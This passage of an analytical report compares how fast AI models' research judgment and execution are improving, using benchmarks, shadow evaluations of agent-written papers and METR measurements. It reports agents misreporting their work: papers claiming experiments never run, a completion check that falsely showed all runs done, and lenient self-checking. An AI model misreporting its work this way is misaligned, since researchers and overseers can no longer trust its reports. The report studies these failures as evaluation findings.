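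This is a true series that starts with a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since then. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the error from repeating the last score and ends at the noise floor. On that curve, models would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The date depends on the assumed shape of the curve, since no model has yet come close to the floor.

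The test has no human baseline. A smaller prediction error also doesn't always mean better choices. Suppose two experiments would give losses of 3.47 and 3.49. A model that predicts 3.50 and 3.51 has an average error of 0.025 but ranks the better experiment first. Another model that predicts 3.48 for both has an average error of 0.01, but its predictions don't show which experiment is better. Measuring how often models rank two proposed experiments correctly would better match the decision a researcher has to make.

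### Why the results differ

Three of the headline scores are close to 60 percent, but this is a coincidence. The tests define a right answer differently and require models to look different distances ahead.

| Test | Source of the right answer | Distance ahead | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next steps (Anthropic) | A judge that knows how the session ended | The rest of a session | 51% to 64% in five months |
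| TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | Researchers' preferences | A four-month project | Best 60%, experts 77%, guessing 50% |
| TASTE-BENCH (Pan and colleagues) | Recorded outcomes | From no distance to the end of a run | Best 59.7%, guessing 25% |
| Predictions (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Measured scores | One experiment | Half the gap closed |

TASTE scores models on their agreement with expert researchers, who can be wrong. Baig and colleagues analyzed the researchers' discussions and found that 23 percent of the disagreements were mainly about facts that experiments might settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21 percent were about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which no experiment can settle. A model that judged proposals better than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. TASTE can therefore show that a model has learned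 experts' preferences, but not that its judgment is better than theirs.

Recorded outcomes avoid this problem but are affected by luck. A sensible choice can fail because of a bug, and a poor one can succeed. Pan and colleagues filter out forks where the choice doesn't clearly explain the result, but most of their labels still depend on one or two runs. Rerunning both directions several times would make the labels more reliable but take far more compute.

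Distance to the evidence probably explains some of the disagreement too. On TASTE-BENCH, the same models do much worse when the evidence is further away, even though the scoring is the same. TASTE's proposals describe months of work, so its low scores fit this pattern. The researchers' 77 percent measures agreement between researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals, so it doesn't show that people can predict that far ahead.

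Poor foresight also matters less when a mistake wastes little time. Opus 5 scored 51 percent on TASTE but above the human experts on TasteVal, where it proposed about 22 experiments per run and received the result of each one. A model that often picks the wrong direction first can still do well if results come back within an hour or two, but it would do much worse if each choice committed a team to four months of work.

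The models' ranking also changes from test to test. GPT-5.6 Sol led TASTE-BENCH but scored 48 percent on TASTE and had a compute multiplier of only 0.59 on TasteVal. Opus 5 was 4 points behind it on TASTE-BENCH but more than twice as efficient on TasteVal. A model's score on one kind of decision therefore poorly predicts its score on another.

The evidence that newer models choose better comes mainly from Anthropic's test and the prediction test, where the outcome is fairly close. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score about the same on TASTE-BENCH, but this is only weak evidence against improvement, because the two models are also close on TasteVal, at 0.47 and 0.59 with widely overlapping intervals. Running older flagship models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on TASTE-BENCH would be a much better test, and its questions and evaluation code are already public.

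## Can whole open-ended projects be compared across generations?

A model could make most individual decisions well and still produce poor research, for example by never giving up on a plan that isn't working. To test for this, evaluators have to give the model a whole project. Two studies have given the same kind of project to successive models. The newer models' papers scored higher in both, but both studies relied on AI graders. A third study has the most careful human grading but hasn't yet compared generations.

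### Two unpublished papers

The third study, by Kirgis and colleagues, introduced shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and then the paper's authors, who have spent months on that question, grade the result. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

The Personas paper, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights. The TabPFN paper, led from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions about tables of data without retraining for each table. Its goal is an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

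Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs, a virtual machine and open web access. It could start subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to patch a bug that crashed sessions, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

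The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), Personas got 2 and TabPFN got 1. Twelve of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30 percent.

The engineering went much better than the coauthors had expected. The agents repaired broken processor environments, ran hundreds of experiments and prepared complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this had thought the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The authors were also impressed by the literature reviews, and they found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents' problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

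### How the Personas agent narrowed its project

In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early, so they told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, got some basic positive results, and dropped the other two after 5 hours.

The agent set out to show that training a trait into a model's weights would also change behavior the training hadn't targeted. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used its computing time to confirm the negative result on larger models. After its reviewer subagent scored the draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the follow-up experiments the reviewer had asked for. One of them compared the agent's method with a competing method on the same training budget and overturned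 the paper's main claim.

The agent then reported that it had finished, although its own review still rated the work below a weak accept. When given the extra day, it spent nine hours on one new method, which failed. It had used just over a third of its model budget.

The human review shows how committing early weakened the agent's work. The agent had studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that seemed hand-picked, and its results didn't hold when it expanded the set to ten. After training the model on text typical of a trait, it measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. A researcher who was still comparing methods on the second day would have had time to find better traits and a better measure.

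Kirgis and colleagues found five failures that recurred across the runs:

- **Judging the standard for publishable research.** The agents drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
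- **Responding creatively to criticism.** The AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the human ones, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Backtracking.** The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, and it spent them on a negative result.
- **Managing resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
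- **Following instructions over a long run.** Both papers broke the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The first three are failures of research judgment as defined here. The page limit is a matter of following instructions. Unspent money is harder to classify. It reflects research judgment if the agent stopped early because it thought further experiments were pointless, but not if the agent lost track of the deadline.

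### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results. Codex sent the agent a new review and restarted it whenever it stopped early. The agent still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one at scale or for writing. But it found and used real data whose distribution had shifted, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

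This comparison makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the failures. It can't show which model has better judgment, because the model and the scaffold changed together. Kirgis and colleagues also describe the run's weaknesses without reporting a score from the TabPFN authors.

### Why two rejections aren't a trend

The study consists of five runs: two pilots of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, the two main runs, and the GPT-5.6 Sol repeat. The authors graded only the main runs. The pilots had weaker literature reviews and worse writing, so the method can detect differences in quality, but this difference came from a reasoning setting, not a new model generation.

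The graders were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The Personas reviewer complained that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, though he said he wouldn't put that comment in a real review. Such bias is a concern, but it probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agents' own reviewer had no information about the human papers and also never recommended acceptance.

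Kirgis and colleagues also disclose a possible bias in that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They acknowledge that two questions can't represent all AI research and that the original authors had far more time and computing power. They doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left money unspent and the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. That is plausible for these agents, but a newer model might make better use of a second week.

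The researchers planned follow-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, and were seeking access to Fable 5 without Anthropic's limits on AI research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the project's leaders promised to repeat the evaluations regularly and invited people who disagree with them to join. No results from later models appear to have been published by early December 2026.

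One-off measurements are common in this field. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) looked for later results on several tests of research agents and found none. One of them was PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21 percent on it.

### Fifteen projects for nine agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October, is the closest thing to a comparison across generations. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists connected with US national laboratories to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each of nine agents attempted every project once, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve its work.

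These projects are less open than a shadow evaluation, because the scientists set the direction and listed what a successful paper must contain. They still require judgment, since in about half of them the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question, such as one that finds where a theory stops matching a simulation.

An AI judge checked each paper against two lists. The integrity list covers whether the work is honest and traceable, and the direction list covers whether the paper includes the required materials and meets the scientist's conditions. A paper is valid only if it passes every item on both lists. None of the 135 papers did, so the main score can't distinguish the agents, but the share of items passed can, as these results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models show. The last two columns count papers out of 15.

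| Model | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers claiming work never done | Papers missing a scientific target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 9 | 9 |
| Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 9 | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 11 | 9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 1 | 9 |

In the four months from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the share of direction items passed rose by 20 points and the share of integrity items by 25. The last column shows no similar improvement in meeting the scientist's targets. Every Anthropic model missed at least one target in 9 of the 15 projects, and OpenAI's newer model did so more often than its older one. This count is crude because it treats a paper that narrowly misses one target the same as one that misses them all. But it suggests that the newer models improved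 more at reporting their work accurately and completely than at getting the scientific result.

The papers' analysis improved somewhat between generations. The judge found it inadequate in 13 papers by Opus 4.8 and 10 by Opus 5.5, and in 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 by GPT-6 Astra. With one attempt per project, differences of two or three papers could be chance.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also had the highest scores. It may favor its own work, so its lead over Opus 5.5 is doubtful. The rise in scores across Anthropic's models is harder to explain this way, since the judge isn't one of them and they all ran in Anthropic's own scaffold.

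To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticize anonymous papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Agreement fell to 83 percent on major weaknesses and 64 percent on scientific quality and impact, counting only comments that the lists covered. A judge that failed every item would also agree with most criticisms, so this agreement is weak evidence of whether the judge is too harsh. The check also left out papers by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose high scores most need confirming.

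Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found familiar failures. Agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 runs and failed to backtrack in 34. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the required efficiency and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials, but it wrote the paper instead of returning to the method.

In another case, Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It built its completion check from this incomplete schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started.

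The two studies disagree about Opus 4.8's honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in its papers, while Lee and colleagues found claims of work never done in 9 of 15. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five false or invented results that way. Differences in instructions may therefore explain part of the disagreement. If so, an evaluator who added such an instruction between generations could mistake its effect for an improvement in the model's honesty.

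### One paper-writing system with successive models

Another way to build a series is to keep the same automated research system and replace the model inside it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* with The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. They used models released from 2023 to mid-2025, from GPT-4 to Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had an Automated Reviewer score the papers.

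Scores rose with the model's release date, which explained about half of their variation (R² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this a "clear scaling law". The trend is statistically significant, but each point averages only three or six papers, and the fitted line combines two versions of the system. One starts from code that people supply, while the other writes its own and searches through many variants of an experiment. If newer models ran mostly in one version, part of the rise is due to scaffold drift.

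It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from judgment. By default, the version that writes its own code uses OpenAI's o3 to propose ideas and criticize experiments, and Sonnet 4 to plan and code the experiments. Lu and colleagues mention choosing other models when they describe the planning and coding role. If o3 kept proposing the ideas throughout, better papers in that version would be partly due to better code.

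The grader, called the Automated Reviewer, is the bigger problem. It combines five AI reviews into one decision. Lu and colleagues tested it against decisions from ICLR, a major AI conference, and compared it with the human reviewers in NeurIPS's two-committee experiment.

| Reviewer | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

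Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on papers that should be accepted and papers that should be rejected. The Automated Reviewer is right on 83 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 66 percent. Human reviewers have the same balanced accuracy, but they err more often on papers that should be accepted. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, so it is least reliable on poor papers, and AI-written papers have mostly been poor.

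An AI reviewer's accuracy on human papers may not carry over to AI papers. A newer model that writes more fluently could get higher scores for equally weak experiments. In the shadow evaluations, for example, one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other AI reviewers criticized heavily. Lee and colleagues add that an AI reviewer can approve a paper whose experiments never took place as described.

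Human reviewers saw only three of The AI Scientist's papers, at an ICLR workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions. One averaged 6.33, above the acceptance threshold. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the test didn't compare generations. It would be useful for human experts to grade a random sample of papers from the oldest and newest models without knowing which model wrote each one. The series also ends before December 2025, when TasteVal's trend sped up, so it can't confirm or contradict the acceleration.

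### Hiding the score on TasteVal

Opus 4.8 came close to the human experts on TasteVal but wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. One difference is that TasteVal returns a score after almost every experiment, while in open-ended research people usually have to work out for themselves how to judge their progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by making "messy" versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that its work would be scored, but not how, and removed the validation data and scores. On the nine-language task, this would be like asking for a good multilingual model without saying that every language counts equally, so a Researcher might reasonably neglect Zulu.

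| Model | Score visible | Score hidden | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |

Hiding the score roughly halved both compute multipliers, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the score and would probably also have done worse without it, so the hidden-score multipliers are likely lower than they would be if models and experts had worked under the same conditions.

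For tracking a series of models, the gap between them matters more. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9.5 times as efficient with it hidden. These results do not suggest that the newer model's progress depends on seeing the score, but the intervals are wide enough that there could still be a considerable difference between the two conditions.

The models also differed in how they measured their own progress. Both built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data. Scores on that held-out data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good measure of progress is an important part of research judgment, and the newer model was clearly better at it here.

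The test covers only one way a project can be open-ended. It still had a fixed problem and a hidden score, so a Researcher couldn't waste a week on a question nobody cares about, as an agent writing a paper can.

### How original the solutions were

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether better scores came from new ideas. They took 30 official submissions from each of 18 models, 540 in total, and had Fable 5.0 search the literature and categorize each one. The examples here are invented but based on the nine-language task.

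| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | An equal split with a better learning rate |
| Composed | Combines published methods in a new way | A known spam filter with a known rule for weighting languages |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published method | A filter rebuilt to judge each page against others in its own language |
| Invented | Contains a structural part with no precedent | A new principle for choosing text |

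None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones. Modified submissions did become more common. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than 1 in 30, but several later models did. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier of 0.5 or higher were composed, while most from runs below that were tuned.

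Of the human experts' submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent (about two of 24) modified, so the experts invented nothing either. A 40-hour budget and a clear score favor adapting known methods, and this test can't show whether models would invent something on a project that required it.

The labels come from a single model, and Jaffe and Sherburn report no human check of them. A labeler good at finding precedents could miss a real invention by matching it to something only loosely similar. The trend toward modified methods is more reliable than the absolute shares because the same labeler judged every model. But with only 30 submissions per model, a rise from 1 to 4, for example, could easily be chance.

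### Building a real series

Shadow evaluations can't reuse a paper once it is public, as the Personas paper has been since July 2026. Each round therefore needs new papers, which differ in difficulty. If Opus 4.8 scored 2 on one paper and Opus 5.5 scored 3 on another, the higher score might only mean that the second paper's question was easier.

The solution is to run an older and a newer model on every new paper before it becomes public, and to compare their scores on that paper. Averaging the differences over many papers removes the effect of difficulty. The number of papers needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement is roughly

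n = (2.8 × SD / gain)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' scores and gain is the true average improvement. If the SD is 1.2 points on the six-point scale, detecting a gain of one point takes about 12 papers, and detecting half a point takes about 46. Twelve papers with two models each would have a model budget of $72,000 at $3,000 per run, plus processors. Finding 12 groups of authors willing to share unpublished work and write two careful reviews is probably harder than finding the money.

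As on TasteVal, models scored in two consecutive rounds can link the scores from those rounds. Suppose Opus 4.8 averages 1.5 and Opus 5.5 averages 2.5 in one round, and in the next round Opus 5.5 averages 2.0 and its successor averages 3.5. The successor's total gain over Opus 4.8 is 1.0 + 1.5, or 2.5 points. Comparing the raw averages of 1.5 and 3.5 would give only 2.0, because the second set of papers was harder.

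The authors will know that an AI wrote the papers, but they needn't know which model wrote each one. Lee and colleagues already gave their scientists anonymous papers in random order. An expert who hasn't worked on the question could review the same papers, to check whether the authors just prefer their own approach.

In a pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively, so a series that included even older models would have the same scaffold problem that TasteVal had with GPT-4.

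Final grades may also be too coarse while most papers get a 1 or a 2. Evaluators could therefore also track specific decisions in the logs, such as how long an agent explored before committing, whether it ever restarted the project, and whether it dealt with the most serious criticism it received. The Personas agent, for example, explored for 5 of a planned 42 hours. If the next model explored for 30 hours and still had its paper rejected, the grade might not change, but the logs would show that it committed later. More exploration isn't always better, so evaluators would also need to check whether agents that explored longer wrote better papers.

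## Has judgment lagged, matched or outpaced execution?

Models still execute research better than they direct it, but that gap doesn't show which skill is improving faster. Since December 2025, their judgment about experiments has improved as quickly as their execution on some scales, and several times more slowly on others. Nobody has published a rate of improvement for the most open-ended parts of research.

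Progress in judgment and execution is hard to compare because the tests share no unit. Evaluators measure execution in hours of human work or in the speed of a program, and judgment as a ratio of computing times or a percentage of good choices. A program can become 52 times as fast, but a score of 51 percent can't double because it can't exceed 100. Converting every result to a doubling time expresses them all in months, but the quantity that doubles still differs from test to test.

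### How fast execution has improved

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that METR's time horizon was doubling roughly every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven months. It gave three examples: four minutes for Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. These three models by themselves don't show an acceleration, because the horizon rose 22-fold from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7, doubling every 2.7 months, and eightfold from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, doubling every four months.

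METR's latest measurements, from November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

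The choice of tasks can noticeably change the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time since 2024 after enlarging its task suite in January, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89 (3.6 months to 2.9). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If the doubling times for execution and judgment differ by less than a month, the choice of tasks alone could therefore explain the difference.

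Anthropic has its own fixed test of execution. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a set of correctness checks. Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026, which works out to one doubling every 2.7 months. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

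This counts as execution because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance, but the model also decides what to try after each timed run. Some of the 17-fold gain may therefore come from better choices. In TasteVal, the goal and the measure are also fixed, but a separate agent writes the code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured progress in working time. METR randomly assigned people to use Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup between models released about four months apart.

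### How the verdict changes with the scale

The table puts the main trends side by side. They cover different periods, and the TasteVal compute figure applies only since December 2025.

| Test | Skill | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Execution | Length of task | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's code-speedup test | Execution | Speed of the program | 2.7 months |
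| TasteVal's compute multiplier | Judgment | Efficiency with experimental compute | 3.0 months |
| TasteVal's performance multiplier | Judgment | Quality of the final result | 14.6 months |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Judgment | Odds of beating the researcher | 6.5 months |

Judgment has kept pace according to the compute multiplier and lagged badly according to the performance multiplier. The performance multiplier might seem the fairer comparison with the code-speedup test, since both describe the final result. But the speedup test divides one running time by another, while TasteVal measures how far a score has moved from a naive solution toward an expert's. Scoring the speedup test in TasteVal's way, with the original program at 0 and the human's 4x at 1, gives

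s = (1 − 1/speedup) / (1 − 1/4)

Opus 4 then scores 0.89 and Mythos Preview 1.31. On this scale, execution has improved only 1.5-fold in 11 months. At that rate it doubles every 20 months, more slowly than TasteVal's performance multiplier does. Both versions are accurate. A 3x speedup already removes two thirds of the running time, so a 52x speedup can't remove much more in absolute terms.

The METR pilot allows a closer comparison because it also measured how much sooner people reached the same result. It found a 1.8-fold gain over about four months, while TasteVal's recent trend implies a gain of about 2.5-fold over the same length of time. By this comparison, judgment improved slightly faster. The evidence is weak because the pilot covered one task and counted human hours rather than processor hours. The participants also used their own judgment, which may have reduced the difference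 between the models.

The next-step test, in which the share of moments where Claude beat the researcher rose from 51 to 64 percent in five months, shows the problem with percentages. The win rate grew 1.25-fold, which would mean one doubling every 15 months if a percentage could keep doubling. The loss rate fell from 49 to 36 percent, which means it halves every 11 months. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

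odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds rose 1.7-fold, from 1.04 (0.51/0.49) to 1.78 (0.64/0.36), which is one doubling every 6.5 months. The same improvement can therefore look more than twice as fast in odds as in raw proportions.

METR's time horizon can also be expressed in odds, which allows a direct comparison with the next-step test. In METR's fitted curve, the odds of passing a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon and β is the steepness. If β is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds on every task, so a horizon that doubles every four months means the odds do too, faster than the 6.5 months they take to double on the next-step test. If β is 0.6, each doubling of the horizon raises the odds only 1.5-fold, so they double every 6.7 months, about the same as on the next-step test. Whether judgment has lagged execution or kept pace with it can therefore depend on β.

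On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, the success rate rose by 50 points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In these tasks, such as finding out why an upgrade was crashing thousands of training jobs, the engineer supplied the goal and Claude had to find the method. The odds of success rose from 0.35 to 3.2, doubling every 1.9 months. That is over three times as fast as the growth in Claude's odds of choosing a better next step than a researcher. But the tasks changed from month to month, and a Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded.

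The next-step figure is also very imprecise. With 129 moments, and if the two models' results are independent, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time of the odds runs from about 3.4 months to nearly eight years. That range includes both the pace of the execution trends and almost no progress.

### Comparing each skill with its own past

The ratio of a skill's recent pace to its earlier pace has no unit, so it can be compared across tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides such a ratio for well-specified work. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

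Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

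With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Growth in TasteVal's compute multiplier sped up much more. Its doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0 in December 2025, a 4.7-fold increase in pace. Part of this increase reflects faster progress in general ability. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the general ability index before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Dividing these figures by the doubling times shows that the index rose about 1.1 points a month before the break and 1.5 after it, a 1.4-fold increase that matches METR's ratio for all developers. The remaining 3.4-fold increase comes from judgment improving faster for each point of general ability.

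This is the best evidence that judgment has recently outpaced other skills, but it has three weaknesses. One is that the estimate of 4.6 points is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 3.1 to 8.8. Even at 8.8, the models would be gaining judgment faster per point than before the break.

The index also has no natural unit. If a point at the top of the scale represented more real ability than a point lower down, judgment would seem to accelerate relative to the index even if its relationship to real ability had not changed. To explain the whole effect, a recent point would have to represent about 3.4 times as much ability as an early one. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could easily explain part of the effect.

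The index also covers more than execution. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. If execution has sped up more than general ability has, judgment's advantage over execution is smaller than its advantage over the index. Rerunning the comparison with a coding-only score would help measure that difference.

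Another approach is to check whether the same models are good at both judgment and execution. Pan and colleagues compared 11 models' scores on TASTE-BENCH with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The correlation was 0.63, so scores on one test explain about 39 percent of the variation in scores on the other. The top four models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 4.0 points of each other on that test, but their TASTE-BENCH scores spanned 10.7 points.

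This suggests that judgment is at least partly distinct from execution, though the evidence is thin. With 11 models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.89. The correlation was 0.37 on the software questions alone, but both figures are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. SWE-bench Verified is also an imperfect measure because it is contaminated and the top models' scores are close together, both of which can lower a correlation. And because most of the models are about the same age, the result can't show which skill has improved faster.

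### Behind, but by how much?

One skill can be behind another and still be improving faster. Suppose that, on some common scale, execution stands at 8 and doubles every four months, while judgment stands at 1 and doubles every three months. Judgment is gaining, but it would take three years to catch up.

The dates on which models passed skilled people in execution and in judgment give a rough measure of the gap. If Anthropic's models improved exponentially at a steady rate from 3x to 52x, their execution passed the human level of 4x in about June 2025. The first model to score above the experts on TasteVal was Opus 5.0, released in July 2026, so judgment passed the human level about a year after execution.

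TasteVal's human standard is more demanding than the speedup test's, because it uses the best expert attempt over 40 hours of processor time, while the 4x speedup is what one person manages in a working day. If the speedup test had required 10x, the models would have passed it in about October 2025, and the lag would still be around nine months.

On less well-defined work, judgment hasn't reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic had similarly reported in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

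In its November update, METR tested judgment directly by having models design new AI evaluations for its own staff to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But the designs had improved. Faisal reports that METR placed every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now places Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is progress on a task with no automatic score, but two labels aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR has only a few such tasks.

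Execution is also much weaker on real work than the headline trends suggest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Because execution varies this much by task, there is no single level of execution to compare judgment with.

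In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. He found that the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

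If Naam is right, METR's 3.6-month figure overstates how quickly execution improves in practice. TasteVal's tasks are also unusually tidy, so its three-month figure may overstate progress in judgment just as much, and Naam's point doesn't show that judgment has outpaced execution. Tidy tests of one skill should be compared with tidy tests of the other. For messy work, OpenAI has a short series on execution, but there is no comparable series on judgment.

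### Will judgment keep up?

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. These precedents are some evidence, but a list of skills that models eventually learned leaves out any skills they still lack. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher, although it thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

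The training experiment by Pan and colleagues provides better support. Some of the model's gain in judgment carried over to new tasks, and the trained model also completed more held-out software tasks. Ordinary training can therefore improve at least this kind of judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training for experimental judgment directly. If the recent trend is only a by-product of general progress, deliberate training could make it steeper.

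The main objection is that this training requires knowing which choice was right. Pan and colleagues could use test results and recorded scores for this, but it may take months to see whether a research direction succeeds, and even then people may disagree about whether it was worth pursuing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked best where a computer can check each attempt in seconds.

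The leaders of the shadow evaluations, in which experts rejected both papers written by AI agents, build on this objection. In AI as Normal Technology, they accept that agents will speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making AI systems more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement, because the parts of research that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. The underlying rule is Amdahl's law:

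overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

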